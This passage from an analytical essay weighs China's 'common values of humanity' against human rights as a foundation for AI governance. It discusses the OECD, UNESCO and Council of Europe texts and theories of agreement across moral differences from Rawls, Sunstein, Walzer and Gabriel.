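The remaining disagreement is about whether a value keeps some core meaning wherever people hold it. A universalist might say that justice everywhere forbids courts to convict people they know to be innocent. If common values have no such core, peoples who "share" justice may use the same word for different things. Common values that do have a core are universal values with room for local variation, and the contrast between common and universal values is much smaller than Wang suggests.

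*Common Values of Humanity*, an article in a journal of Beihang University in Beijing, instead treats value as a relation between a subject with needs and an object that can meet them, as water has value for a thirsty person. The subject is humanity, and the object is a "global community of shared future", the Chinese government's term for the world order it wants. The six values are the qualities this community must have to meet humanity's needs. On this view, they are human values in the sense that they are in humanity's interest.

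The article also distinguishes common values from a "common value orientation", and argues that China's orientation can "theoretically and practically" become humanity's. Suppose China thinks that AI policy should put development first. This Chinese orientation would become a common one if other countries adopted it. Other governments that promote their norms abroad hope for something similar.

This is hard to reconcile with Wang's view, though. If all interpretations are relative, it isn't clear why everyone should adopt one country's. Bandurski and colleagues report that China's diplomats at the UN alternate between promising cooperation and making veiled threats. Adopting the Chinese orientation under such pressure doesn't show that a government agrees with it.

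### An argument in four steps

Chinese officials seldom set out their reasoning as an argument, but one is easy to reconstruct. The first three steps come from China Diplomacy's *Global Civilization Initiative*, the text of another Chinese proposal from 2023, and the conclusion comes from the AI documents:

1. All peoples share the six values.
2. Each country realises them in its own way.
3. No country may impose its reading on another.
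4. So AI should follow the shared list and respect each country's system.

China's principle holds that all peoples share the six values. The rankings that Schwartz and Bardi collected support part of this claim, since justice, equality and freedom belong to types of value that most nations rank near the top. The evidence for peace is less clear, because many of the societies in the study by Curry and colleagues praised bravery, which can include bravery in war. Neither study directly tested support for democracy or development. He Yin asserts that a broad consensus on the six values has formed over the past decade, but cites no poll and names no government outside China.

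China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues for common values without giving evidence: "We objectively have common interests, which inevitably requires common values." But countries can share interests without sharing values. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences because both feared an arms race, even though they disagreed profoundly about freedom and democracy.

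The premise also refers to "peoples", which lets a government speak for everyone in its country. Bandurski and colleagues mention the Chinese protesters who demanded democracy and human rights in late 2022. Their government also endorsed democracy, but plainly meant something different by it.

Under this principle, each country realises the common values in its own way. This can mean that different institutions serve the same value, which universalists would accept. Britain has a king and France has a president, for example, but both hold competitive elections. It can also mean that each government decides for itself what counts as realising a value. A government could then jail every opposition candidate and still claim to have its own form of democracy.

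The argument depends on the stronger meaning. Under the weaker one, outsiders could still object that a country was failing to realise freedom at all, and AI developers would have no general duty to respect its system. For example, China calls itself a "democracy that works" in a 2021 white paper cited by Bandurski and colleagues. People can dispute this claim under the weaker meaning, but under the stronger one it is true because the Chinese government made it.

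**No country may impose its reading of the common values on another.** Almost everyone opposes invading a country to change its values, but it is less clear whether sanctions, trade conditions or a critical UN report also count as imposition. An article from the party journal Qiushi, on a site run by China Daily (2023), lists refraining from "ideological confrontation" among "the fundamental requirements of our shared human values". If public criticism is a form of confrontation, this rule protects governments from criticism as well as force.

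The philosopher Bernard Williams identified a problem with this kind of reasoning in 1972. It starts from the claim that values are relative to each society and concludes that no society should interfere with another, but that conclusion is not relative, because it is meant to hold for all societies. A ban on imposing values that binds every country, in the same sense and at all times, looks very much like a universal value as Wang defines one.

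China could reply that the ban rests on consent. Xi appealed in 2015 to the UN Charter, and states accept its principle of sovereign equality when they join the UN. This is a good reply, but it also weakens China's position, because states have consented to human rights treaties too.

So AI should follow the shared list and respect each country's system, but these two instructions can conflict. Suppose a Chinese company offers a chatbot in a country where insulting the king is a crime, and a student asks it for the best arguments against the monarchy. Freedom is a reason to answer, but the 2023 Initiative requires the company to follow the law if the law forbids answering. The same chatbot could answer in full in a country without such a law.

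The company obeyed local law in both countries, as companies usually do, so the six values made no difference. The Initiative contains one possible limit on this deference to local law, a request to "respect the relevant international laws". If these include human rights treaties that bind the kingdom, it is harder for the company to refuse the student's question.

### Guidance and breaches

Even when values and law don't conflict, the list may be too open to guide conduct. Suppose a police force wants an AI system that prevents riots by identifying everyone who attends protests. Peace may be a reason to build it and freedom is a reason not to. The list doesn't rank them, so an engineer who sincerely held all six values could decide either way.

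Other parts of the Chinese documents are more definite. Under the 2021 norms, people may refuse an AI service and stop interacting with it at any time. The 2023 Initiative tells developers to avoid discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender. An engineer could work with these provisions, which means that the objection applies to the list and not to everything around it. (For chatbots at home, Chinese rules use a different list, the core socialist values.)

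A more serious difficulty is that the ban on imposing an interpretation may leave nobody able to establish that a country has violated the list. Suppose a government uses AI to score its citizens' loyalty, refuses public jobs to those with low scores, and calls this justice for the loyal. To show that the scheme is unjust, a neighbouring government has to explain what justice requires, and the first government can answer that its neighbour is imposing a foreign interpretation. The first government can give the same answer to any outside critic, however good the criticism.

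According to Bandurski and colleagues, Chinese authorities routinely present their crackdowns in Xinjiang and Hong Kong as good governance and the protection of human rights.

A defender of the principle could say that some acts violate the common values on any honest reading. Nobody can plausibly describe invading a neighbour as peace. The Initiative also identifies some breaches, such as using AI to interfere in another country's affairs. But in these cases the injured party is a state, which can complain on its own behalf without telling another state how to govern. When a government turns AI on its own citizens, the victims live under the system that other countries are supposed to respect.

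### States and persons

Some critics think the principle's purpose is to protect states. The China specialist Godement (2020) argues in *China's Promotion of New Global Values* that the order China wants rests on "national sovereignty as an absolute principle" and free trade on terms that favour China. China's AI documents fit this description only partly. In the 2023 Initiative, China assigns "equal rights to develop and use AI" to countries, but it also calls for the protection of personal privacy.

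The critics' case therefore depends more on practice than on the texts. Bandurski and colleagues argue that China's leaders put stability, which they treat as the people's collective interest, above individual rights. They also say Xi's message to foreigners differs from his message to the party. In Qiushi in 2019, he rejected "constitutionalism", "separation of powers" and "judicial independence" as a Western path, but at the UN in 2020, he called on the world to uphold the six values.

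These statements are compatible, since someone can want freedom and reject American institutions. The treatment of individual critics is better evidence. Xu Zhangrun, a law professor, criticised Xi's concentration of power in a 2020 essay. Bandurski and colleagues recount that the authorities detained him and Tsinghua University dismissed him. It is hard to see how this treatment advanced "freedom" in any sense of the word.

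In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a set of expert comments on the July speech, DigiChina editor Johanna Costigan tests Beijing's calls for respect for other cultures against Taiwan's effort to develop its own large language model. Taiwan wants to depend less on Chinese models and training data. Its model uses Taiwanese government data, the languages of Taiwan's ethnic minorities and traditional Chinese characters, which mainland China has replaced with a simplified script. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the project.

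The project seems to match what Chinese officials recommend. Sun said in August that China "actively supports countries in AI model R&D based on their own languages". But Costigan is making a prediction, and she reports no Chinese action against the model. Beijing could also oppose the model without contradicting Xi, who spoke of the cultures "of different countries", because the Chinese government regards Taiwan as part of China.

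The drawback of that defence is that the protection for cultures belongs only to states that Beijing recognises. A speaker of one of Taiwan's minority languages has a culture as distinctive as anyone's, but can't claim the protection that Xi described.

### The charge of Western pressure

Chinese officials and scholars reply that the greater danger comes from powerful countries that treat their own values as everyone's. The foreign ministry complains that "some countries are forcefully imposing their own values and models on others" and forming exclusive groups under the pretext of "de-risking", a Western term for reducing economic dependence on China. Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist who then worked in Singapore, writes in the Wilson Center's publication that many Western scholars seek to understand China in order to change it according to their own standards.

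Critics of Beijing concede some of this. Bandurski and colleagues write that China's account of democracy and human rights has gained support because it addresses "real grievances about perceived Western hypocrisy and global inequalities". Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to DigiChina's collection, thinks developing countries that can't afford the best American models, and don't want to follow rules they had no part in writing, may welcome an alternative based in Shanghai. She won't be convinced it is succeeding until a broader range of countries joins.

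Hypocrisy doesn't show that a value is invalid. Torture is still wrong when a government that condemns it abroad practises it at home. The charge of hypocrisy is a much stronger objection to letting powerful states decide who has broken the rules, because they can overlook their allies' violations and punish their rivals. But this doesn't justify letting each government judge its own conduct, since it has at least as much interest in the verdict.

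Yao Xu, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives a more conciliatory defence. In *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*, Yao (2026) argues that good global governance "does not require every country to replicate the same model". Under such governance, countries look for common ground while acknowledging their differences, then make new rules through continual coordination. Few universalists would disagree, but countries that coordinate this way will sometimes have to tell one of the group that its practice falls outside the common ground.

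Wang Xuedian of Shandong University believes that there are "multiple modernities", meaning several legitimate ways of being a modern society, and he criticises the West for imposing its own. But he recognises that differences need some limit. He warns that when these models embody the core interests of different countries, diversity "may lead to disorderly competition or even loss of control" (translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Wang Xuedian*). His solution is China's global initiatives, above all the Global Civilization Initiative. Under that initiative, countries should not impose their values on one another, which restrains a country that interferes abroad but not one that mistreats its own people.

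## Human rights as the content of common values

China's principle leaves each government to judge whether it has realised the common values. Defining "human values" as human rights would mean that a government accused of a violation isn't the only judge of its own case, because human rights treaties set out the rights in numbered articles, which courts and UN bodies interpret. Nearly all states have accepted some of these treaties, so holding them to the ones they have accepted would not impose foreign values on them.

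The six common values gave the company no definite answer about the student who asks a chatbot for the best arguments against the monarchy. But if the kingdom is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 19 protects the student's freedom to seek information and ideas. The Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the Covenant, wrote in 2011 that heads of state are legitimately open to criticism, and it expressed concern about laws against insulting them. The kingdom could still keep its law, but it would find it harder to dismiss the objection as a foreign interpretation, because it chose to join the Covenant.

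### Consent and compliance

According to the UN's human rights office, every member state has ratified at least one of the nine core human rights treaties, and 80% have ratified four or more, but they haven't all ratified the same ones. China has ratified the 1966 covenant on economic, social and cultural rights but has only signed the one on civil and political rights. The United States has done the opposite. As a result, China is not bound by the main treaty guarantee of free expression, and the United States is not bound by the main treaty right to health. The Universal Declaration covers both subjects, but it is not a treaty.

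Reservations narrow the agreement further. When Saudi Arabia joined the convention on discrimination against women in 2000, it declared that it had no duty to observe any term that conflicted with Islamic law. Several European governments objected that such a general reservation left it unclear what Saudi Arabia had accepted.

Even a government that fully consents to a human rights treaty may not comply with it. North Korea, one of the most repressive states in the world, joined the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1981, which gave it a legal duty to respect free expression. It tried to withdraw in 1997, but the Human Rights Committee then concluded that parties cannot leave, so it is still bound. In 2014, a UN inquiry found that the North Korean government was committing crimes against humanity.

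Researchers disagree about how much human rights treaties change governments' behaviour. In a 2002 study of 166 countries, the legal scholar Oona Hathaway found that ratification was not reliably associated with better treatment of citizens. Some countries that ratified treaties had worse records than similar countries that hadn't. In a 2009 book, the political scientist Beth Simmons found more improvement, mainly in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. Citizens there had both a reason to use a treaty against their government and some chance of success in court or in politics.

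These findings limit what the argument from consent can prove. It answers the complaint that outsiders are imposing their values, because the state accepted the standard. It doesn't show that the government holds the value, let alone that its people do, since a government can accept a standard without asking its people, as North Korea's did.

### Interpretation by courts and committees

Human rights treaties use general words too. Article 17 of the Covenant forbids "arbitrary" interference with privacy, and a police chief and a protester will disagree about what is arbitrary. But the treaties have an advantage over a bare list of values because judges have had to apply them in deciding cases.

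One of these cases concerned AI. In 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him online, apparently used facial recognition to identify him, and arrested him in the metro a few days later. The European Court of Human Rights asked whether the interference with his rights had a basis in law, pursued a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. In 2023, the court ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression, since he had protested peacefully and endangered nobody.

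This judgment is useful to an engineer whose client wants to identify everyone at a protest. The values of peace and freedom conflicted, but the court's test requires the police to show that they need such an intrusive tool. The judgment did little for people in Russia, because by then the Council of Europe had expelled the country and Russia had passed a law against carrying out the court's new judgments.

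Interpreters also disagree with one another. In 2014, the European Court upheld a French ban on covering one's face in public, partly because it accepted France's argument about the conditions for "living together". Four years later, the UN Human Rights Committee found that France had violated the religious freedom of two women convicted under the same law. The two bodies were interpreting treaties with almost identical wording on religious freedom.

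Europe, the Americas and Africa have regional human rights courts, though not every state accepts their authority. Asia as a whole has none, and the UN committees' findings do not bind governments as a court's judgment does. So people in much of the world have a written list of rights and some expert interpretation of it, but no court outside their own country to enforce those rights.

### The 1947 inquiry and its critics

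A state's acceptance of human rights does not show that people of different cultures have reason to accept them. In 1947, while a UN commission was drafting the Universal Declaration, UNESCO sent scholars and public figures a questionnaire about the philosophical basis of human rights. Several dozen replied. Mohandas Gandhi wrote that rights come from duties well performed. The Chinese philosopher Lo Chung-shu wrote that earlier Chinese thinkers had seldom discussed human rights in the Western way, but had long recognised that the people had a right to overthrow an oppressive ruler.

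The French philosopher Jacques Maritain introduced the published collection. He described a UNESCO meeting where someone was astonished that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The supporters replied that "we agree about the rights but on condition no one asks us why". Maritain thought rights rested on natural law, but he did not expect everyone to agree. He hoped for practical agreement on what governments must and must not do. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, similarly looks for fair principles for AI that people can endorse despite different moral beliefs.

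The American Anthropological Association gave the UN commission a much less hopeful answer in the same year. In a statement drafted by Melville Herskovits, the association asked how the declaration could apply to all people and not just express the values of Western Europe and America. It argued that people develop their personalities through their culture, so respect for individuals requires respect for cultural differences. It also argued that scientists had found no way to rank cultures, and that values are relative to the culture they come from.

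A duty to respect cultural differences is itself a moral standard for everyone, so the statement has the same difficulty that Bernard Williams found in relativism generally. The statement also left room to oppose governments that oppress their people or conquer others, by appealing to those peoples' underlying values. In 1948, the anthropologist Julian Steward raised the more practical objection that anthropologists could not both tolerate all cultures and pick out the parts they disliked. The association adopted a declaration supporting human rights in 1999.

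In *Letters to the Contrary* (2018), the anthropologist Mark Goodale found from the archives that most replies to the UNESCO inquiry came from men in Western Europe and North America, and that many of them were sceptical of the project or wanted something quite different. The UN commission had not asked for UNESCO's conclusions and declined to circulate them to member states. Goodale was challenging the usual account, in which philosophers surveyed the world's traditions, found common ground and so gave the Universal Declaration its foundation.

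If Goodale is right, the inquiry doesn't prove that the world's cultures agreed on human rights in 1947. But Maritain's idea doesn't depend on the inquiry, because people can agree on a rule for different reasons whether or not UNESCO's respondents did.

The drafting commission is better evidence of outside influence on the text than the inquiry. P. C. Chang of China opposed basing the declaration on God or nature, because many people believed in neither. Hansa Mehta of India objected that "all men" in the first article might exclude women, and the final version of the article begins "All human beings". The General Assembly adopted the declaration in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Saudi Arabia abstained after objecting to the right to change one's religion. Most of Africa and much of Asia had no vote, because European states still ruled them.

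### The Bangkok and Vienna declarations

Many former colonies had joined the UN by 1993, when it held a world conference on human rights in Vienna. Asian governments met in Bangkok beforehand to agree on a position. Their declaration accepted that human rights are "universal in nature" but called for attention to "national and regional particularities" and to different historical, cultural and religious backgrounds. The governments also stressed sovereignty and non-interference, and opposed using human rights to apply political pressure.

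This is close to Chinese officials' current position on common values, although the Bangkok governments used the word "universal". The governments could not plausibly claim to speak for all Asians, because Asian civil society groups met in the same city and took a different view in their own declaration. The groups argued that defending human rights does not encroach on sovereignty, and that people should not tolerate cultural practices that violate universally accepted rights, including women's rights.

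In Vienna, 171 states adopted a declaration by consensus. It repeats the Bangkok phrase about particularities, but only as something to bear in mind, and the same sentence gives states the duty to protect all human rights "regardless of their political, economic and cultural systems". The declaration also calls the protection of human rights a legitimate concern of the international community, which contradicts the view that criticizing a state's human rights record is always interference.

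China joined that consensus. Joining doesn't prove agreement, but the declaration shows that in 1993 no government was willing to be the only one denying that human rights are universal.

In *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen disputed the cultural argument, made by leaders such as Singapore's former prime minister Lee Kuan Yew, that Asians place order and discipline above political freedom. Sen replied that Asia contains most of the world's people and has no single set of values. He cited the Indian emperor Ashoka, whose inscriptions in the third century BC urged his subjects to tolerate one another's beliefs. He also cited Confucius, who advised a man who wanted to serve a prince to tell the prince the truth even if it offended him.

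Sen also pointed out that Western tradition is no more uniform. Plato and Augustine valued order and discipline highly, and Aristotle's defence of freedom excluded women and slaves. Universal political liberty is a recent idea everywhere. He added that systematic research had not confirmed the claim that authoritarian government makes economies grow faster.

This is a strong reply to the claim that Asian culture is opposed to freedom, but weaker evidence that human rights are common across cultures. Ashoka's subjects enjoyed tolerance because the emperor favoured it, and they had no claim against a successor who changed the policy. But Sen doesn't need an ancient precedent for every right. If people have good reasons to want protection from their rulers, those reasons apply to a woman in Singapore whatever her ancestors believed.

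### The OECD's change of heading

AI texts use human rights in several ways. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is soft law, and it contains five principles for everyone who plays an active part in developing or running AI systems, including companies. In 2024, the OECD revised the second principle:

| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Human-centred values and fairness" | "Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", with fairness and privacy as examples |
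| What AI actors should respect | The rule of law, human rights and democratic values | The same, plus "human-centred values" |
| First items in the list of values | Freedom, dignity and autonomy | Non-discrimination and equality |

The OECD says it expanded some headings "for clarity". This fits the text, because the principle had called for respect for human rights since 2019 and only the heading left them out. The OECD also kept the vaguer phrase "human-centred values", moving it from the heading into the paragraph. It now appears there beside human rights as if it meant something further, but the text doesn't explain what it adds.

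The new version also responds to chatbots and image generators by stating that AI actors should address misinformation amplified by AI while respecting freedom of expression and other rights under international law. Digital Policy Alert, a monitor of digital regulation, considers the amendments to this principle substantial and those to other existing provisions minor.

The wording of a heading matters because many readers read only the heading. In its *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation*, the OECD (2024) compared national AI strategies with its principles and reported that most focused on "human-centred values and fairness", among other things. A reader could not tell from this heading whether a strategy mentioned human rights.

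The change also affects what people think governments have accepted. OECD's *Evolving with innovation* counts 47 jurisdictions that endorse the principles, and China isn't one of them. But in June 2019, G20 leaders, including Xi, welcomed AI principles taken from the OECD's text. Those principles kept the old heading and the sentence under it about respecting the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. A diplomat who wants China to accept a mention of human rights in an AI text can therefore point out that it has accepted one before.

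### Harmony and interconnectedness at UNESCO

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It lists four values:

- respect for human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity;
- a flourishing environment and ecosystems;
- diversity and inclusiveness;
- "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies".

The draft that UNESCO's group of 24 experts completed in September 2020 called the fourth value "living in harmony and peace". It described a search for "non-conflictual" relations that tended towards "consensus with others". The text that governments negotiated in 2021 dropped "harmony" and "non-conflictual", added "just", and replaced "consensus with others" with "care for others".

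The two versions don't show which delegations wanted these changes or why. The changes matter for someone like a journalist who exposes corruption. She disturbs harmony and breaks a consensus, but she may well make her society more just. Chinese leaders had also used "harmonious society" as a slogan in the 2000s, and Chinese internet users joked that censors "harmonised" a post when they deleted it. Delegates who knew this had a reason to be wary of the word. But the word has other associations too, such as the "harmony with nature" that Bolivia has promoted at the UN since 2009.

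The final text kept the draft's idea of interconnectedness, and in both versions every human being belongs to a greater whole. In the draft, that whole is diminished when others are diminished, which closely resembles Desmond Tutu's explanation of ubuntu, a southern African idea that a person is a person through other people. In the final text, the whole thrives when all its parts are able to thrive.

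The value of interconnected societies goes beyond a list of individual claims, but under UNESCO's text it cannot override those claims. AI actors should promote such societies in ways consistent with human rights, and any limit on a right must have a lawful basis and be necessary and proportionate. The states that adopted the text, including China, also agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time.

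The Recommendation isn't binding, but it is the best evidence that states with very different political systems can accept a list of values for AI that begins with human rights.

### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Council of Europe (2024) went further than the OECD and UNESCO by putting human rights into a treaty on AI. Suppose a city in a state bound by the treaty uses an AI system to decide which benefit claimants to investigate for fraud, and a mother loses her payments after the system flags her.

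The state must have measures to prevent discrimination and protect her privacy (Articles 10 and 11). Where its existing human rights obligations require a remedy, it must ensure that she can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to an authority (Article 14). Officials must assess and monitor the system's risks and, where appropriate, test it before its first use (Article 16). If the state considers some use of AI incompatible with human rights, it must assess whether to ban that use.

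An independent body in each country oversees compliance. The state also reports to a conference of the parties within two years and periodically after that. The convention creates no court, and if two states disagree about what the text means, they negotiate. The mother can't bring a complaint to the conference, but she could still go to the European Court of Human Rights under the older European Convention on Human Rights, if her state is a party to it and she has exhausted the remedies at home.

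Some duties are weaker than they appear. States must "ensure" safeguards where an AI system significantly affects human rights, but need only "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with a machine. Each state applies the general principles in a way that suits its legal system. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who called the obligations "overbroad and fraught with caveats" and doubted that anyone could enforce them.

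The drafting history supports part of this criticism. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Stoyanova (2025) compared the published drafts. The drafts from 2022 and early 2023 contained specific rights, such as a right to have a human review a decision, and applied directly to both private and public actors. In July 2023, the drafters removed the direct regulation of companies and most of the specific rights. Civil society groups blamed non-European states such as the United States, but Stoyanova considers any one state's influence hard to document because the Council keeps national positions secret.

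She doesn't conclude that the final duties are weak. Governments chose a framework convention, a treaty that sets broad principles and leaves the details to each state, partly because detailed rules seemed premature and more states would join this type of treaty. A court can still give abstract duties a definite meaning by reading them together with existing human rights law.

### Companies and national security in the convention

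The convention covers AI use by public authorities and by private firms acting for them, so the state has the same duties if a city hires a contractor to run its fraud system. For other private activity, such as a bank using AI to refuse loans, the state must "address" the risks. It can do so by applying the convention's principles to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", which may include voluntary ones.

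The Dutch Treaty Database records three choices so far. Norway will apply the principles to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. A customer of the bank might therefore have a legal claim in one country and only an industry code in another.

States don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, and it doesn't cover national defence at all. Fanucci worries that governments can describe almost anything as a matter of national security. The convention still requires security activities to be consistent with international law, including human rights law. So an intelligence agency that uses AI to track journalists could escape the convention's duties on testing and transparency but would remain bound by the privacy treaties its state has ratified. The EU's AI Act similarly excludes systems used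 exclusively for national security, according to an EU document on EU Monitor.

The convention also excludes research on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could train a powerful model and keep it in the laboratory without the convention's duties applying.

### Who shares the "shared values"

The preamble calls for a "globally applicable" framework that preserves "shared values", and for cooperation with "other States that share the same values". The second phrase suggests that some states don't share them. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) quotes Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council's secretary general, who likewise spoke of "states in different continents which share the same values". In this usage, the shared values belong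 to a group of like-minded states. Some of these states also believe that the values are justified for everyone, but the treaty doesn't depend on everyone's agreement.

China would have trouble joining the group. Article 5 requires states to try to keep AI from being used to undermine the separation of powers and judicial independence, two of the ideas that Xi rejected in Qiushi as a Western path. A state that did not help draft the treaty also needs an invitation, and all existing parties must consent to it. Eleven states from outside the Council took part in the drafting, none of them African.

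The Council of Europe says the 21 signatories include "all G7 members", but France, Germany and Italy have not signed separately and are covered only through the EU. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database still listed only the EU's ratification. The convention needed four more, and even if four states had ratified it immediately, it could not have entered into force before February 2027.

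The mother in the example can't rely on Article 14 anywhere until the convention enters into force. Some descriptions call the convention "binding" without mentioning this. It is a binding type of agreement, but as of late 2026 it did not yet require anyone to carry out its duties.

### Do human rights reach AI companies?

Human rights treaties bind states, but companies build most AI and decide how it behaves. Suppose no law forbids criticism of the king, but the chatbot's developer wants to sell to the palace and trains the model to refuse to answer the student's question. The company has not violated Article 19 of the Covenant, because it isn't a party to it. The student can look for another chatbot, but if every developer makes the same choice, she has lost much of what the right was supposed to protect.

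Defenders of human rights can partly answer this objection by pointing out that states must protect people from abuse by private parties as well as refrain from abuse themselves, so a government can violate a treaty by failing to regulate. Stoyanova reads the AI convention this way. If a bank's model rejects loan applicants because of their ethnicity and the government does nothing, the applicants have a complaint against the government.

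Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies also have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, even if local law doesn't require it. They should look for harms they might cause, prevent them and provide a remedy when harm occurs. The principles are not binding, and a company that ignores them may face no consequence beyond bad publicity.

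This objection shows that human rights treaties are not enough to govern AI. It is a reason for national laws that turn rights into duties for companies, as the EU's AI Act does for some uses. It is not a reason to prefer the common values of humanity to human rights, because those six values bind neither companies nor states.

Human rights are also an incomplete guide to what an AI model should say. In Hogenhout's layered scheme, they supply only the core values. Most of a chatbot's conversations raise no question of rights. A developer can learn from human rights law that a model should not discriminate, but not whether it should encourage a man to forgive his brother.

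### Groups, nature and future people

Because human rights mostly belong to individuals, they may not cover harms to groups, to nature and to people who don't yet exist. African governments have drawn attention to some of these harms. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which recognises ubuntu and sorts the risks of AI into four kinds: environmental, system-level, structural and risks to African values. The environmental risks include electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres that threaten water supplies. The risks to African values include the loss of indigenous knowledge and cultural identity.

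The Council of Europe convention deals with the environment only briefly. Its preamble encourages states to consider wider effects on health, the environment and jobs. States should also consider environmental implications in public consultations, but no article requires data centres to limit their water use.

Human rights law is broader than this convention. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights gives peoples a right to development and to a satisfactory environment. In 2022, the UN General Assembly recognised a human right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment by 161 votes to none, with China and Russia among eight abstentions. If a data centre dries up a village's wells, the villagers can also appeal to their right to water.

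According to Okolo and Raji, the African strategy counts efforts to undermine human rights and democracy among the risks to African values. It therefore doesn't treat human rights as a foreign alternative to those values.

Other losses are harder to describe as rights violations. If AI models work well in English and badly in Yoruba, young Nigerians may increasingly use English because it is convenient. Each of them chooses freely, but Yoruba can still decline as a result. The Covenant forbids states from denying minorities the use of their own language, but it does not address a company that trains its model on too little Yoruba.

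A project that might kill everyone threatens every living person's right to life, so human rights give a strong reason to stop it. But they don't easily account for the loss of the people who would have lived later, since on the usual view someone who never exists has no rights to violate. A state that wants an AI agreement to protect humanity's long-term survival would need to name that survival as a separate value.

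## Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

Maritain hoped that governments could agree on rights without agreeing on why people have them. The same approach is attractive for AI because negotiators could write rules without first settling what "human values" means. Such agreements can take at least four forms, and some work much better than others in hard cases.

Suppose delegates adopt the clause "AI must respect human dignity". A few years later, a care home wants to give a woman with dementia an AI companion that imitates her dead husband's voice on the phone. She is frightened most evenings but calms down when she thinks he has called.

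### Four kinds of agreement

An **overlapping consensus**, in John Rawls's sense, is agreement on principles by people who each support them for reasons from their own moral outlook. Rawls contrasted it with a truce like the one in sixteenth-century Europe between Catholics and Protestants, who tolerated one another only while neither side could win. In an overlapping consensus, a group would keep to the principles even if it became strong enough to ignore them.

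A Catholic might accept the dignity clause because God made people in his image, a Kantian because people can reason and choose for themselves, and a Confucian because anyone can become good. They share the principle and a rough sense of what it requires, but they might still disagree about the care home. The Kantian will probably object to the lie, while the Confucian may care more about whether the woman's children agreed to it and still visit her. Whoever loses that argument still has their own reasons to keep the clause.

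An **incompletely theorised agreement** is agreement on a particular rule or outcome without agreement on the theory behind it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term in 1995 to describe judges who agree on how to decide a case but not on a general theory of law. He also gave the example of protecting endangered species, which some people support for nature's own sake and others because a rare plant might yield a medicine.

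Here "dignity" would be a label for a set of verdicts, for example that AI must not make sexual images of real people without their consent. To decide about the care home, the parties would have to reason by analogy. Imitating the husband is like making a fake sexual image because it uses a man's likeness without his permission, but it is also like playing his widow an old recording. Without a shared theory, the parties can't say which resemblance matters more. They could still settle this case, perhaps by allowing the voice if the husband consented before he died, and leave the next case open.

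**Thin morality** is Michael Walzer's term for what people from different moral cultures recognise in one another's protests. In *Thick and Thin* (1994), he recalls seeing pictures of people marching in Prague in 1989 with signs saying "Truth" and "Justice". He understood at once that they wanted their leaders to stop lying and the police to stop arresting people arbitrarily, although he knew little about the rest of their moral outlook. Walzer calls a society's full set of moral ideas "thick", and he thinks the thin part emerges from it in a crisis rather than being a foundation that all societies started from.

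People almost anywhere would see a violation of dignity if prison guards used AI to invent humiliations for prisoners. People share no such reaction to the care home case, so each society would rely on its own thick ideas about honesty, marriage and old age.

**Constructive ambiguity** is deliberately vague wording that lets parties who disagree sign the same text. The classic example is UN Security Council Resolution 242 (1967), which called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text leaves out "the" before "territories", so Israel could argue that it didn't have to leave all of them. The French text more naturally means all of them.

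If delegates adopted the dignity clause in this way, they would agree only on its wording. Each government could claim that the clause supported its own policy on care homes, and the dispute that the drafters had postponed would begin. The clause might still be worth having, because critics could quote it and diplomats could use it as a starting point.

The signed text looks the same in all four cases. One way to tell them apart would be to ask each party privately how it would apply the clause to a dozen examples. If the answers varied widely, the parties would have agreed only on the wording. Diplomats have good reason not to try this just before a deadline, since it could expose disagreements they have no time to resolve.

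### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel argues against training AI models on a single moral doctrine, even if the developer believes it is the true one. Following Rawls, he holds that reasonable people have different beliefs about value, and that evidence and argument alone are unlikely to bring them to agree, even on a correct view. Building AI on one doctrine would impose it on everyone else, and with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination. So he looks for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair.

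One of his proposals is to align AI with a global overlapping consensus. A society could use its own principles of justice instead, but those may be oppressive, and societies with decent but different principles still conflict. AI may also be as hard to divide by country as the internet has been.

Human rights are the obvious candidate for such a consensus, since scholars have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But Gabriel argues that rights against being harmed, which have wide support, leave much of an AI system's conduct open, and that rights to goods such as health care would give designers more guidance but have less support.

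The other candidate for an overlapping consensus is the common ground among AI ethics codes. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt objected in 2019 that words like "fair" and "dignity" in these codes are too vague to guide action and hide deep disagreement. In effect, he was saying that the codes' admirers mistake constructive ambiguity for an overlapping consensus. Gabriel takes the objection seriously and suggests that talk of a consensus on AI "may be premature".

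Gabriel also considers what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, Rawls's thought experiment in which nobody knows their own moral beliefs or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be poor has reason to reject a rule that favours the rich. Gabriel expects people behind the veil to want safe AI. More tentatively, he thinks they might want opportunities for human control and oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. On a strong version of this last principle, AI would count as aligned only if it benefited the world's worst-off people.

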